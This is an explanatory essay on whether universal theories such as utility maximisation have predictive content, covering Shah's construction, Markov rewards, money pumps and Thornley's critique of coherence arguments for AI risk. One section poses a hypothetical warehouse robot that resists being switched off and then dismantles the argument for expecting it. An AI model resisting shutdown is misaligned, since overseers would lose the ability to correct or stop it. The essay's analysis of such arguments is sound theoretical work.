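# Vacuous generality in arguments about AI agents and minds

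## What it means for a theory to fit any behaviour

Some theories of agents and minds apply to everything. Decision theorists can describe any rule of behaviour as maximising some quantity. A universal learner, an idealised prediction method from the theory of computation, can learn any pattern that a computer program could produce. Proponents of the free energy principle, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, hold that it is true of anything that persists. An observer can describe any object, even a thermostat or a rock, as having beliefs and desires. Researchers use these theories to argue about whether advanced AI systems would seek power and which systems have minds.

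If a description fits a system whatever the system does, the fact that it fits does not help predict what the system will do next. Critics call such a description vacuous. The *content* of a theory is what it excludes, so a theory compatible with every possible observation has none. A theory with wide scope can still have a great deal of content, as the law of conservation of energy does, although it covers every physical process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that one can restate the law as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine.

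### Histories, policies and utility functions

A *history* is the full sequence of a system's observations and actions up to some moment. For a chess program, it is the list of moves both sides have made so far. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Two chess programs may play the same game and still have different policies, because they would have responded differently to some other opening. Someone watching a system sees one history and has to guess the rest of the policy.

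A *utility function* u assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the textbook definition, which *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) repeats, u represents an agent's preferences when u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly if the agent likes x at least as much as y. Preferences can be represented this way only if they are complete, meaning the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning an agent who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. These two conditions are not always enough. A shopper who ranks baskets by the amount of one good, and uses the amount of a second good only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences, but no utility function represents them if the amounts can vary continuously.

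How much behaviour is ruled out by the claim that an agent maximises a utility function depends on the *outcome domain*, the set of things to which the function may assign numbers. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. If the only outcomes are "tea" and "coffee", and he is not indifferent between them, no single ranking fits both choices. If the outcomes are "tea on a Monday", "coffee on a Tuesday" and so on, his choices are consistent. An outcome domain may contain only states of the world at a moment, or it may contain whole histories, in which case utility can depend on every detail of what the agent did.

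In the standard theory, the *expected utility* of an option with uncertain outcomes is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents computer-checked proofs of the central theorem in this area, gives the example of a traveller for whom Paris has utility 1, Rome 0.7 and a remote village 0. A ticket with an 80 per cent chance of Paris and a 20 per cent chance of the village has expected utility 0.8, so she prefers it to a certain trip to Rome. If the chance of Paris falls to 60 per cent, she prefers Rome.

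John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among such lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. This is a *representation theorem*, a proof that whatever meets certain conditions can be described in a certain form. Agents that satisfy the axioms are *coherent*. The theorem says "as if" because it concerns only the pattern of choices, and the traveller need not have any numbers in her head. With the three destinations fixed as the only outcomes, the theory rules out some patterns of choice. For example, a traveller contradicts it if she prefers Paris to the village, chooses Rome over the 80 per cent ticket, and then gives up Rome for the 60 per cent ticket.

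### A curve through every point

The difference between fitting and having content is easiest to see in a case that has nothing to do with agents. Take any n points on a graph, no two with the same x-value. Some polynomial of degree at most n−1 passes through all of them, and there is a recipe for finding it:

$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \prod_{j\neq i}\frac{x-x_j}{x_i-x_j}$$

Each product equals 1 at its own point and 0 at every other, so multiplying each product by its point's height and adding the results gives a curve that passes through all the points. The division never fails, because the x-values differ. The method doesn't depend on where the points came from.

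The straight line y = 2x + 1 passes through the points (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 5). If the last point were (2, 9) instead, no straight line would fit all three, but the quadratic y = 2x² + 1 would. Wherever the point fell at x = 2, some polynomial of degree two or less would fit. So a scientist who reports only that such a polynomial fits three measurements has said nothing about the measurements. The chance of a perfect fit was 1 whether or not the process behind them was quadratic, so by Bayes' rule the fit leaves the odds unchanged. A straight line could have failed to fit, so its success is some evidence that the process is linear.

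The vacuous claim here is that some curve in the family fits the measurements. A particular curve, such as y = 2x² + 1, gives a height of 19 at x = 3, which a fourth measurement could easily contradict. Similarly, "this system maximises some utility function" may exclude no behaviour, while "this system maximises the number of games it wins" excludes a great deal.

*How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) objected to psychologists' habit of supporting a theory that has adjustable parameters by showing how closely it fits the data. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether other results were likely. Roberts and Pashler found no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

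A flexible family of curves can still be a good starting point. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a polynomial of order 150, which can match pure noise perfectly. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term, so the fitting procedure uses higher-order terms only when the low-order ones don't fit the data well enough. With this penalty, the same polynomial describes data with real structure reasonably well. In a second experiment, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, at every size of dataset tried. The preference for low orders, rather than the family of curves, gives a reason to expect a straight line to continue after the last measurement instead of veering off. That preference is an *added premise*, an assumption beyond the general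 theory that makes a conclusion follow.

### Falsifiability and its limits

The idea that a theory's worth lies in what it rules out comes mostly from Popper. He thought that "no conceivable human behaviour", in words quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could contradict the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler. He considered this their main defect, though their admirers saw it as a strength. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very improbable given the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 observations could have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning incompatible with some possible observation. He also held that a theory with more content is less probable, because it excludes more and so has more ways to be wrong. According to the Stanford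 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel built a similar principle into their 1952 theory of the information in a sentence.

Falsifiability turned out to be a crude way to judge theories. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus off its predicted path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept Newton's mechanics and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Johann Galle found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. Popper liked to cite this as a test that Newton's theory had passed. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had studied with Popper, argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet, and kept Newton's theory. Hilary Putnam added that a prediction often depends on general auxiliary hypotheses as well as the theory, so a failed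 prediction does not show whether the theory or one of those hypotheses is false. Popper eventually accepted that theories rule things out only in combination with such hypotheses.

This concession matters for theories of agents. Excluding nothing by itself is not a serious flaw in a general theory if the theory excludes a good deal once someone supplies the missing assumptions. The Neptune case stands out because Adams and Leverrier wrote down their assumption, a planet at a particular position, and an astronomer looked for it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper on how to judge explanations of the inner workings of neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow a related standard from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation should be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary data.

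A theory can be wrongly called vacuous. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum replied to Popper that Freud had named observations that would refute his own theory, among them phobias in patients with a normal sexual life. Grünbaum thought psychoanalysis was testable but badly supported.

Theorems are unfalsifiable too, and that is not a defect in them. No measurement could refute the result about polynomials, and people who fit curves rely on it. In *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) ask what economists gain from representation theorems, since proving two descriptions equivalent cannot make either fit the data better. If 78 per cent of people in a survey choose consistently with utility maximisation, then 78 per cent choose consistently with the equivalent axioms. Their answer is that such theorems help economists see what they are assuming, though somebody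 who could see all tautologies at a glance would not need them.

A theorem can also identify a theory's content exactly. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, define a theory's empirical content as what remains when the theory is weakened just enough to make only falsifiable claims. Someone who observes choices between pairs of options can test whether preferences are transitive, but not the further claim that a utility function represents them. This result depends on what the observer can record. If the data can show that a person likes x at least as much as y, but never that she does not, then even transitivity cannot be refuted, because a person indifferent among all options would fit every possible data set.

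### Harmless and harmful uses

Researchers often use universal theories harmlessly, most commonly as a shared language. Two economists who both describe consumers as utility maximisers can state their disagreement as one about which function consumers maximise. Gilboa and colleagues argue that such a framework is useful early on, when it is too soon to tell which specific theory fits best.

A theory that can fit any behaviour may also describe some behaviour compactly. A straight line through a thousand points replaces a thousand heights with two numbers. A polynomial of degree 999 needs a thousand numbers, so it saves nothing. Likewise, "it plays to win" is a useful summary of a chess program, but a utility function as long as a table of everything the program would ever do is not. Since such a theory can always supply some description, the description is informative only if it is short.

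Generality can also help prove that something is possible. If a designer wants a curve through certain points, the polynomial theorem shows that one exists. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the generality of utility theory in this way in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, so a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the world. Engineers might therefore try to build capable systems that don't pursue such goals.

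The harmful use begins when somebody proves a weak reading of a claim and then relies on a strong one. Consider an invented argument about a robot that carries boxes in a warehouse:

1. Whatever the robot does, it maximises some utility function.
2. A machine that maximises a utility function will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, since it can score nothing more once it is off.
3. So the robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

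Line 1 is provable if "some utility function" may include one that awards a point for whatever the robot's policy dictates. Line 2 is plausible only for a much narrower class of machines, such as a robot that scores by boxes delivered and can foresee what the off switch does. Line 1 is also true of a robot that stops whenever a worker presses the button, since a utility function can give stopping the highest score. Because line 1 is true both of robots that obey the button and of robots that resist it, it gives no reason to expect resistance.

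If a theory is true of every possible system, adding it to an argument rules out no possibilities, so whatever follows from the theory and another premise already follows from that premise alone. For the warehouse robot, the premise would be that it is *goal-directed*, meaning that it reliably brings about certain outcomes (here, delivered boxes) across varied circumstances, and that those circumstances include a worker reaching for the switch. This might be true, and pressing the switch would test it.

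Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, uses the term "Troll's Truism" for an ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another, so that the truth makes the falsehood seem plausible. He calls a larger doctrine built the same way a motte and bailey, after the medieval castle whose defenders lived on pleasant open land (the bailey) and retreated to a tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked. The doctrine's proponent uses the strong claim and retreats to the weak one when criticised. Shackel thinks that a doctrine shown to work this way fails, and that the manoeuvre is dishonest. Neither judgement automatically applies to arguments about AI, because one person may prove a theorem and another may draw a frightening conclusion from it in good faith, and the conclusion may be true for reasons that the theorem does not supply.

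So we should ask three questions about any theory this general. What would it exclude? Which added premise produces the conclusion? Does anyone defend that premise? Wilson's polynomial family excludes nothing that matters. The added premise is the preference for low orders, which is defended by how well the penalised curves perform on fresh data. In the warehouse robot argument, the second premise is left undefended because it is taken to follow from the first.

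Some defences of a theory rely on facts outside it. Shah considers the reply that nobody would build a powerful AI system that merely twitches, and fully agrees. But the argument then rests on facts about the people who build such systems and how they do it, which need their own evidence.

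## The proof that every policy maximises some utility function

The argument about the warehouse robot began with the claim that, whatever the robot does, it maximises some utility function. The proof takes a few lines. This result is easy to confuse with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which sets conditions that an agent can fail to meet. The two results differ mainly in what they count as an outcome.

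### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery assigns probabilities to a fixed set of outcomes. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, A ~ B if the agent is indifferent between them, and pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the four axioms:

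- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen arbitrarily, as on a temperature scale.

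The traveller choosing between Paris, Rome and a remote village shows roughly how the proof works. Her best outcome, Paris, gets a utility of 1, and her worst, the village, gets 0. By continuity, she likes some gamble between Paris and the village exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Rome. The chance of Paris in that gamble is Rome's utility, which is 0.7 for her. By independence, she can replace Rome with this gamble in any lottery without changing how much she likes the lottery. A coin toss between Rome and the village then amounts to a 35 per cent chance of Paris, so she should turn it down for a 40 per cent chance. Every other lottery reduces to a chance of Paris in the same way, and she picks the lottery with the highest chance.

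The theorem therefore provides a compact description of choices. An observer needs 45 entries to record someone's choices between every pair of ten destinations, but a ranking of the ten is enough if the choices are transitive. There are infinitely many lotteries over those destinations, so no list could cover the choices between them, but ten numbers are enough to describe them if the axioms hold.

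The axioms don't restrict what the numbers are, so a traveller who gives the village 1 and Paris 0 satisfies them equally well. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, concludes that "maximise expected utility" is misleading advice, because someone who obeys the axioms is already maximising a utility function and someone who breaks them has none to maximise. Dreier advises attending to the axioms instead.

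Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all four axioms, and completeness attracts the most doubt. Being indifferent between an apple and a banana is a judgement, but a person may have no view about how justice compares with mercy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality does not demand a judgement on every pair, although most decision theorists ask that a person be able to fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. The theorem also takes the agent's probabilities as given, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out. A later theorem by Leonard Savage constructs them from the agent's preferences. The usual arguments for obeying the axioms appeal to money pumps, schemes for extracting sure losses from anyone who breaks them.

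The independence and continuity axioms apply to preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. If every action has one known result, there are no lotteries to compare, and the theorem requires only that the agent can rank the outcomes.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah's 2018 post on coherence arguments exploits this. Suppose that outcomes are whole histories, and that we know an agent's entire policy. Now define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

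$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent receives U at every step, and its total utility is the sum. Following its policy gives it 1 each time, which is the maximum per step. Any other policy gives it 0 at each step where it acts differently. So the agent's policy maximises U, whatever that policy is.

An even simpler way to make a policy optimal is to give every outcome the same utility, but this makes every other policy optimal too. Shah's function is more interesting because it makes the agent's policy better than any policy that behaves differently.

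The construction needs a small fix if the agent's life can end. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the third step. Following this policy earns it three points. If it refuses at the third step, it misses one point, but it can then collect a point a step by doing whatever its policy prescribes after a refusal, and it soon has more than three. The fix is for U to give no points after the first departure from the policy, so that refusing earns two points and switching off earns three.

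No choice could contradict the resulting description. To show that an agent is inconsistent, an observer has to see it choose differently between the same outcomes, but the outcomes here are whole histories, which never repeat. We also have to know the whole policy before we can write U down.

Shah did not present the construction as new. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make the same point about planning in general. For any policy, one can design an objective that it optimises, so a policy is optimal only relative to an objective. They also note a limit for policies that randomise. Such a policy's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the actions it mixes, so some deterministic policy always does at least as well. A random policy can therefore maximise expected utility, but it can never be the only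 policy that does. Ortega and Lee study a different objective, which penalises the agent for departing from a prior policy, and the best policies under it are usually random.

### Two rooms and four policies

A robot can be in one of two rooms, A or B. At each step it can stay or move to the other room. There are four deterministic policies that depend only on the robot's current room: never move, always move, go to A and stay there, and go to B and stay there.

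If utility may depend on the history and the action, Shah's construction makes each of the four policies uniquely optimal. In this example, the utility function doesn't need the history. Assigning a utility of 1 to moving and 0 to staying makes "always move" the best policy, and swapping the two values makes "never move" the best.

Now suppose that the reward depends only on the room in which the robot ends each step. Let A pay 1 and B pay 0, and let each step count for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so that the totals are finite. The four policies then earn:

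| Policy | Total starting in A | Total starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | 10 | 10 |
| Never move | 10 | 0 |
| Always move | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Go to B and remain | 0 | 0 |

If one room gives more reward than the other, going to that room and remaining there is the only policy that is best from both rooms. If the rooms give the same reward, all four policies tie. So no assignment of rewards to the rooms makes "never move" or "always move" uniquely optimal.

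The restriction gives the theory some content. Suppose an observer sees the robot leave A for B. If its reward depends only on the room, and it is not indifferent between the rooms, then B must give more reward and the robot will stay there. If it goes back to A, the theory is wrong. If its reward may depend on the action, the observer can infer nothing about what the robot will do in B.

How much we exclude by restricting utility functions to states of the world depends on what the state includes. If each room has a lamp that lights up when the robot has just moved, a reward for being in a lit room makes "always move" uniquely optimal, even though the reward depends only on the current state. If the state contains a record of everything the robot has done, a utility function over states can reward any behaviour that a utility function over histories can.

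The example also relies on judging policies from both starting points. If the robot always starts in A, "never move" and "go to A and remain" both keep it there for ever, so no reward can favour one over the other, even a reward that depends on actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example of this kind, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

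### Redescribing the outcomes

Philosophers knew the problem in another form well before 2018. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular, so no utility function over the three outcomes represents them. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains how Maurice could defend himself. He could say that staying home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome, so the two ways of staying home are different outcomes. His preferences are then no longer circular, because he ranks "home when offered Rome" first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and "home when offered mountaineering" last.

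Redescriptions like this are sometimes clearly right. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who picks one of two fruits and leaves the other for her host. She picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely picks the small apple over the big one. It would be silly to call her irrational, because taking the big apple is rude when it leaves her host the small one but not when it leaves the orange.

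Broome described what he called the emptiness problem: if any difference between two situations can make their outcomes different, any pattern of choices can be redescribed as consistent, and transitivity excludes nothing. Shah's construction takes redescription as far as it can go, since a history includes everything that led up to the choice.

Broome proposed two ways to limit it. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Maurice is irrational under either rule unless his fear of looking like a coward is a good reason to treat the two evenings at home differently. Both rules depend on judgements about which preferences are reasonable, and the axioms don't supply these. Followers of David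 Hume held that no preference is irrational on its own. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) argued that they could therefore accept neither rule, and would have to let people choose in any pattern at all.

Dreier tried to rescue the Humean position by asking Maurice about a choice he can never face, between mountaineering and staying home after being offered Rome. If Maurice prefers staying home in that case, the context matters to him and his preferences are rational. If he had not noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but did not care about the context, he is irrational. The test therefore depends on what Maurice cares about rather than what he ought to care about. But because he can never face the choice, his behaviour cannot reveal the answer, and someone has to ask him.

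Mamou objects that the test can go wrong in both directions. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice but for a different reason, which is that she gets homesick if she visits Rome when she could have stayed home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as his, but nothing in her story suggests that she would give the answer Dreier requires. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer staying home after being offered Rome over going mountaineering. She passes the test, but her answer is unrelated to why her choices are circular. Dreier could require people to compare every outcome in every context, but Mamou thinks this asks too much of them.

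Mamou thinks decision theory assumes its user has already described the problem in full, including every feature the agent cares about, and so cannot be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. Judging that would take a separate theory, which Mamou thinks philosophers have yet to develop. Philip Pettit argued earlier that decision theory needs a principle for telling outcomes apart, and that everyday psychology should supply it. Their proposals differ, but on all of them transitivity constrains choices only if something outside the axioms limits how finely we may divide outcomes.

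### Rewards that cannot depend on history

Computer scientists limit the outcome domain for practical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal called reward. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising the expected total of such a signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues tried to determine exactly what this hypothesis assumes.

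They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to make the hypothesis true, trivially. The axioms guarantee a utility function u, so let the reward for taking step t after history h be the amount of utility that the step adds:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

When we add up the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the finished history minus that of the empty one. Bowling and colleagues warn that a real agent may be unable to compute such a reward, because in general it would have to remember everything that has happened to it.

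Practitioners mostly use *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step: the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit a Markov reward exactly if they satisfy a fifth axiom as well. Its effect is that utility builds up one step at a time:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here t comes before h, and γ(t) is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the future after step t. Putting the same step in front of two futures can therefore weaken the agent's preference between them or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it.

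Some simple tasks violate this axiom. Suppose the owner of the two-room robot would accept either "go to A and remain" or "go to B and remain", but neither of the other two policies. One acceptable policy stays in A and the other leaves it, so if both are optimal, staying and leaving must be equally good in A. By the same reasoning, they are equally good in B. But then the other two policies, "never move" and "always move", are optimal too. The owner wants the robot to do opposite things in the two rooms, so the right action in B depends on what it does in A. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express a task with this structure. A Markov reward also can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state is just the robot's position.

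Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no such reward, and sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a reward or determines that none exists.

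All this concerns sets and rankings of policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a single policy is still easy to represent. If the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, it is enough to give a reward of 0 for the action it chooses in each state and −1 for any other action. This is Shah's construction with slightly different numbers, and it works because the reward may depend on the action. So any fixed room-by-room routine can be explained as reward maximisation even when the reward cannot depend on history. But a policy that responds to the more distant past can never be uniquely optimal under a Markov reward, because some policy that looks only at the current state always does at least as well. An example is a robot that stays for two steps and then moves, whatever room it is in.

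Skalse and Abate think it more useful to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, because in complex environments training rarely finds the best one. By this stricter standard, Markov rewards can't express most tasks of three common kinds:

- Balancing several objectives. A single reward can do this only by adding the objectives together with fixed weights. It cannot express "maximise whichever of the two totals is lower", for instance, since the best next action may depend on how much of each the agent has already collected.
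- Avoiding risk. A cautious designer might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the agent discounts the future very steeply, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard curves across all possible histories.
- Keeping options open. "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. In any one environment a designer could work out which states allow a return and write a reward to match, but no single reward works in every environment.

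These theorems show that a Markov reward limits what a designer can specify. They are much less useful for working out, by observing a finished system, whether it is maximising anything.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, accepts that we can model any system as an expected utility maximiser, but argues that this requires a trivial notion of its outcomes. In practice, we usually know more about the system. For example, a bacterium has limited energy to swim in search of food, and the theory that it uses this energy efficiently makes predictions that could be false. If they were false, we would learn something about the bacterium or the selection pressures that shaped it.

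*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) uses a less trivial outcome domain. The world is without chance, and the agent values only the state at some final time. In the two-room example, this excludes some behaviour at the last step. A robot that would then stay in whichever room it is in picks A over B in one case and B over A in the other, so it cannot strictly prefer either room. Before the last step, any behaviour is allowed, because the robot can still reach either room in time.

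Wentworth has also argued that the construction works less well once we specify everything a system would do in other circumstances. Whether that is so depends on which circumstances we include. A policy already specifies what the robot would do after every other history, and Shah's function fits all of it. But if we could also ask the robot to choose between lotteries over complete histories, its answers might violate the axioms. The robot would never ordinarily face such choices, which are like the one Dreier put to Maurice.

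Shah agrees that utility theory is informative when applied to a particular system whose resources and outcomes we can identify. He objected to the abstract argument that an AI system will be dangerous merely because it is intelligent and coherent. He wants a reason to expect an AI system to have preferences over states of the world before he reasons as if it does. AI safety researchers disagree about how strong the available reasons are.

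## Whether avoiding sure losses requires maximising expected utility

One reason to expect advanced AI systems to be coherent is that incoherence can lead to losses. The standard illustration is the money pump. Suppose a shopper prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas and apples to cherries, and will pay a cent for each swap she likes. She starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader swaps her apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and then the cherry for her original apple, charging a cent each time, which leaves her with the apple and 97 cents.

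Making all three trades is a *dominated strategy*, meaning it is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. She could have refused every offer and kept her three cents.

This shopper can escape by thinking ahead. She knows that if she accepts the cherry, she will then buy back the apple, which she likes less than the banana. So she buys the banana for one cent, refuses the cherry, and ends up with a fruit she prefers to the apple she started with. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents who know in advance every offer they will get.

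In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew a general conclusion from cases like this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk later argued along similar lines:

1. Unless an agent is representable as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as maximising expected utility.

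These writers often describe line 1 as a theorem, or as the shared conclusion of a family of "coherence theorems". In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none proves line 1.

### The theorems Thornley examined

Three of them are representation theorems: von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's, and one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. None of them is about trades or losses, so we need a separate argument that an agent who breaks their axioms will lose something.

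Dutch book arguments do concern losses. Suppose a gambler thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Reds win the league, and the same for the Blues, but prices a ticket on "Reds or Blues" at 70 cents. At these prices, a bookmaker sells him the combined ticket and buys the two single tickets from him. The later payments cancel out whoever wins the league, so the gambler loses ten cents. He loses because his prices don't add up as probabilities should. But the argument restricts only his degrees of belief, and an agent whose probabilities add up correctly may still have circular or incomplete preferences. Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on how plausibility should behave, doesn't restrict preferences either.

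Thornley finds two mistakes in Omohundro's derivation. It ignores the continuity axiom, and it assumes that preferences without cycles are transitive. If someone prefers cherries to bananas and bananas to apples, but has no view about cherries and apples, her preferences contain no cycle but are not transitive.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His argument for continuity shows that some agents who violate the axiom would pay a fixed amount, such as a cent, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which isn't a sure loss. More importantly for Thornley, the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If nothing requires an agent to have complete preferences, those three arguments lack a premise they need.

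### Refusing what is worse than what you turned down

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always has to choose, because there are two ways to lack a preference between two options. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference, you have what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function over these prizes can represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as the egg alone and as the egg with a dollar, and you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

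Preferences like these are common. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out that people who have them count as irrational under orthodox decision theory and get no advice from it. They argue for revising the theory.

There is a money pump for gaps too. You own the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album for both, then offers you the egg alone for the album. Your preferences permit both swaps, and if you make both, you lose a dollar. But your preferences don't require either swap, and Thornley proposes avoiding the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. When you make the first swap, you turn down the egg and the dollar. The egg alone is worse, so you keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you never preferred the egg alone to the album.

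The policy could force you to act against your preferences only if you had to choose between an option worse than something you had turned down and another that was worse still. If your strict preferences are transitive, both would be worse than what you turned down. You would have seen this coming and taken the earlier option. Thornley assumes here that the agent knows which offers will come and can reason backwards from them. He thinks that when an agent doesn't know, the loss shows its ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

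With incomplete preferences, it can also be unclear what counts as doing worse. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, but the left-hand box also holds a dollar, so it seems you should take it. But however the coin landed, you are choosing between the egg and the album, and you don't prefer either to the other, even when one comes with a dollar. By that reasoning, you may take either box. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that you should compare the boxes by the chances they give you of each prize, and so take the left-hand box.

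### The complete class theorem

One theorem on Thornley's list does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. The statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions made without knowing which of several states the world is in. A decision rule specifies an action, possibly chosen at random, for each observation the decision-maker might make. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A *Bayes* rule has the lowest average loss under some prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to the states.

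Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, summarise what holds when there are finitely many states and all losses are finite:

- Every undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
- Every Bayes rule whose prior gives each state a positive probability is undominated.

A farmer choosing a crop shows how this works. The numbers are her utilities:

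| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 8 | 0 |
| Millet | 2 | 6 |
| Wheat | 3 | 2 |

Neither rice nor millet does better than wheat in both kinds of year. But if she tosses a coin between rice and millet, she can expect 5 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one, so the coin toss dominates wheat. The only undominated rules are rice, millet and random choices between them. Wheat is never best, whatever the probability of a wet year. Rice is best if that probability is at least one half, and millet if it is at most one half. At exactly one half, rice, millet and any random choice between them are equally good.

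To prove the general result, we plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state. Because the farmer can mix rules, the points form a region without dents. No point in the region has higher utility than an undominated rule in one state without having lower utility in another, so we can draw a straight line through that rule with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

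People often state the theorem too strongly. Thornley, for example, says that a rule is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for a prior that gives every state a positive probability. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) originally said this too, until a commenter called jessicata produced a counterexample. In the counterexample, a forecaster states a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1−p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Nothing dominates the rule of always stating 0, because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But stating 0 is best only for someone certain of tails. Demski conceded the point, but suspected that the stronger version might hold if the number of possible actions is finite.

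A prior that rules out some states can also let a dominated rule maximise expected utility. If the farmer is certain of a wet year, rice ties with a hardier variety that yields 8 in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, so she might plant rice even though it does worse in a dry year. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that a Bayes rule cannot be dominated if it is the only one for its prior.

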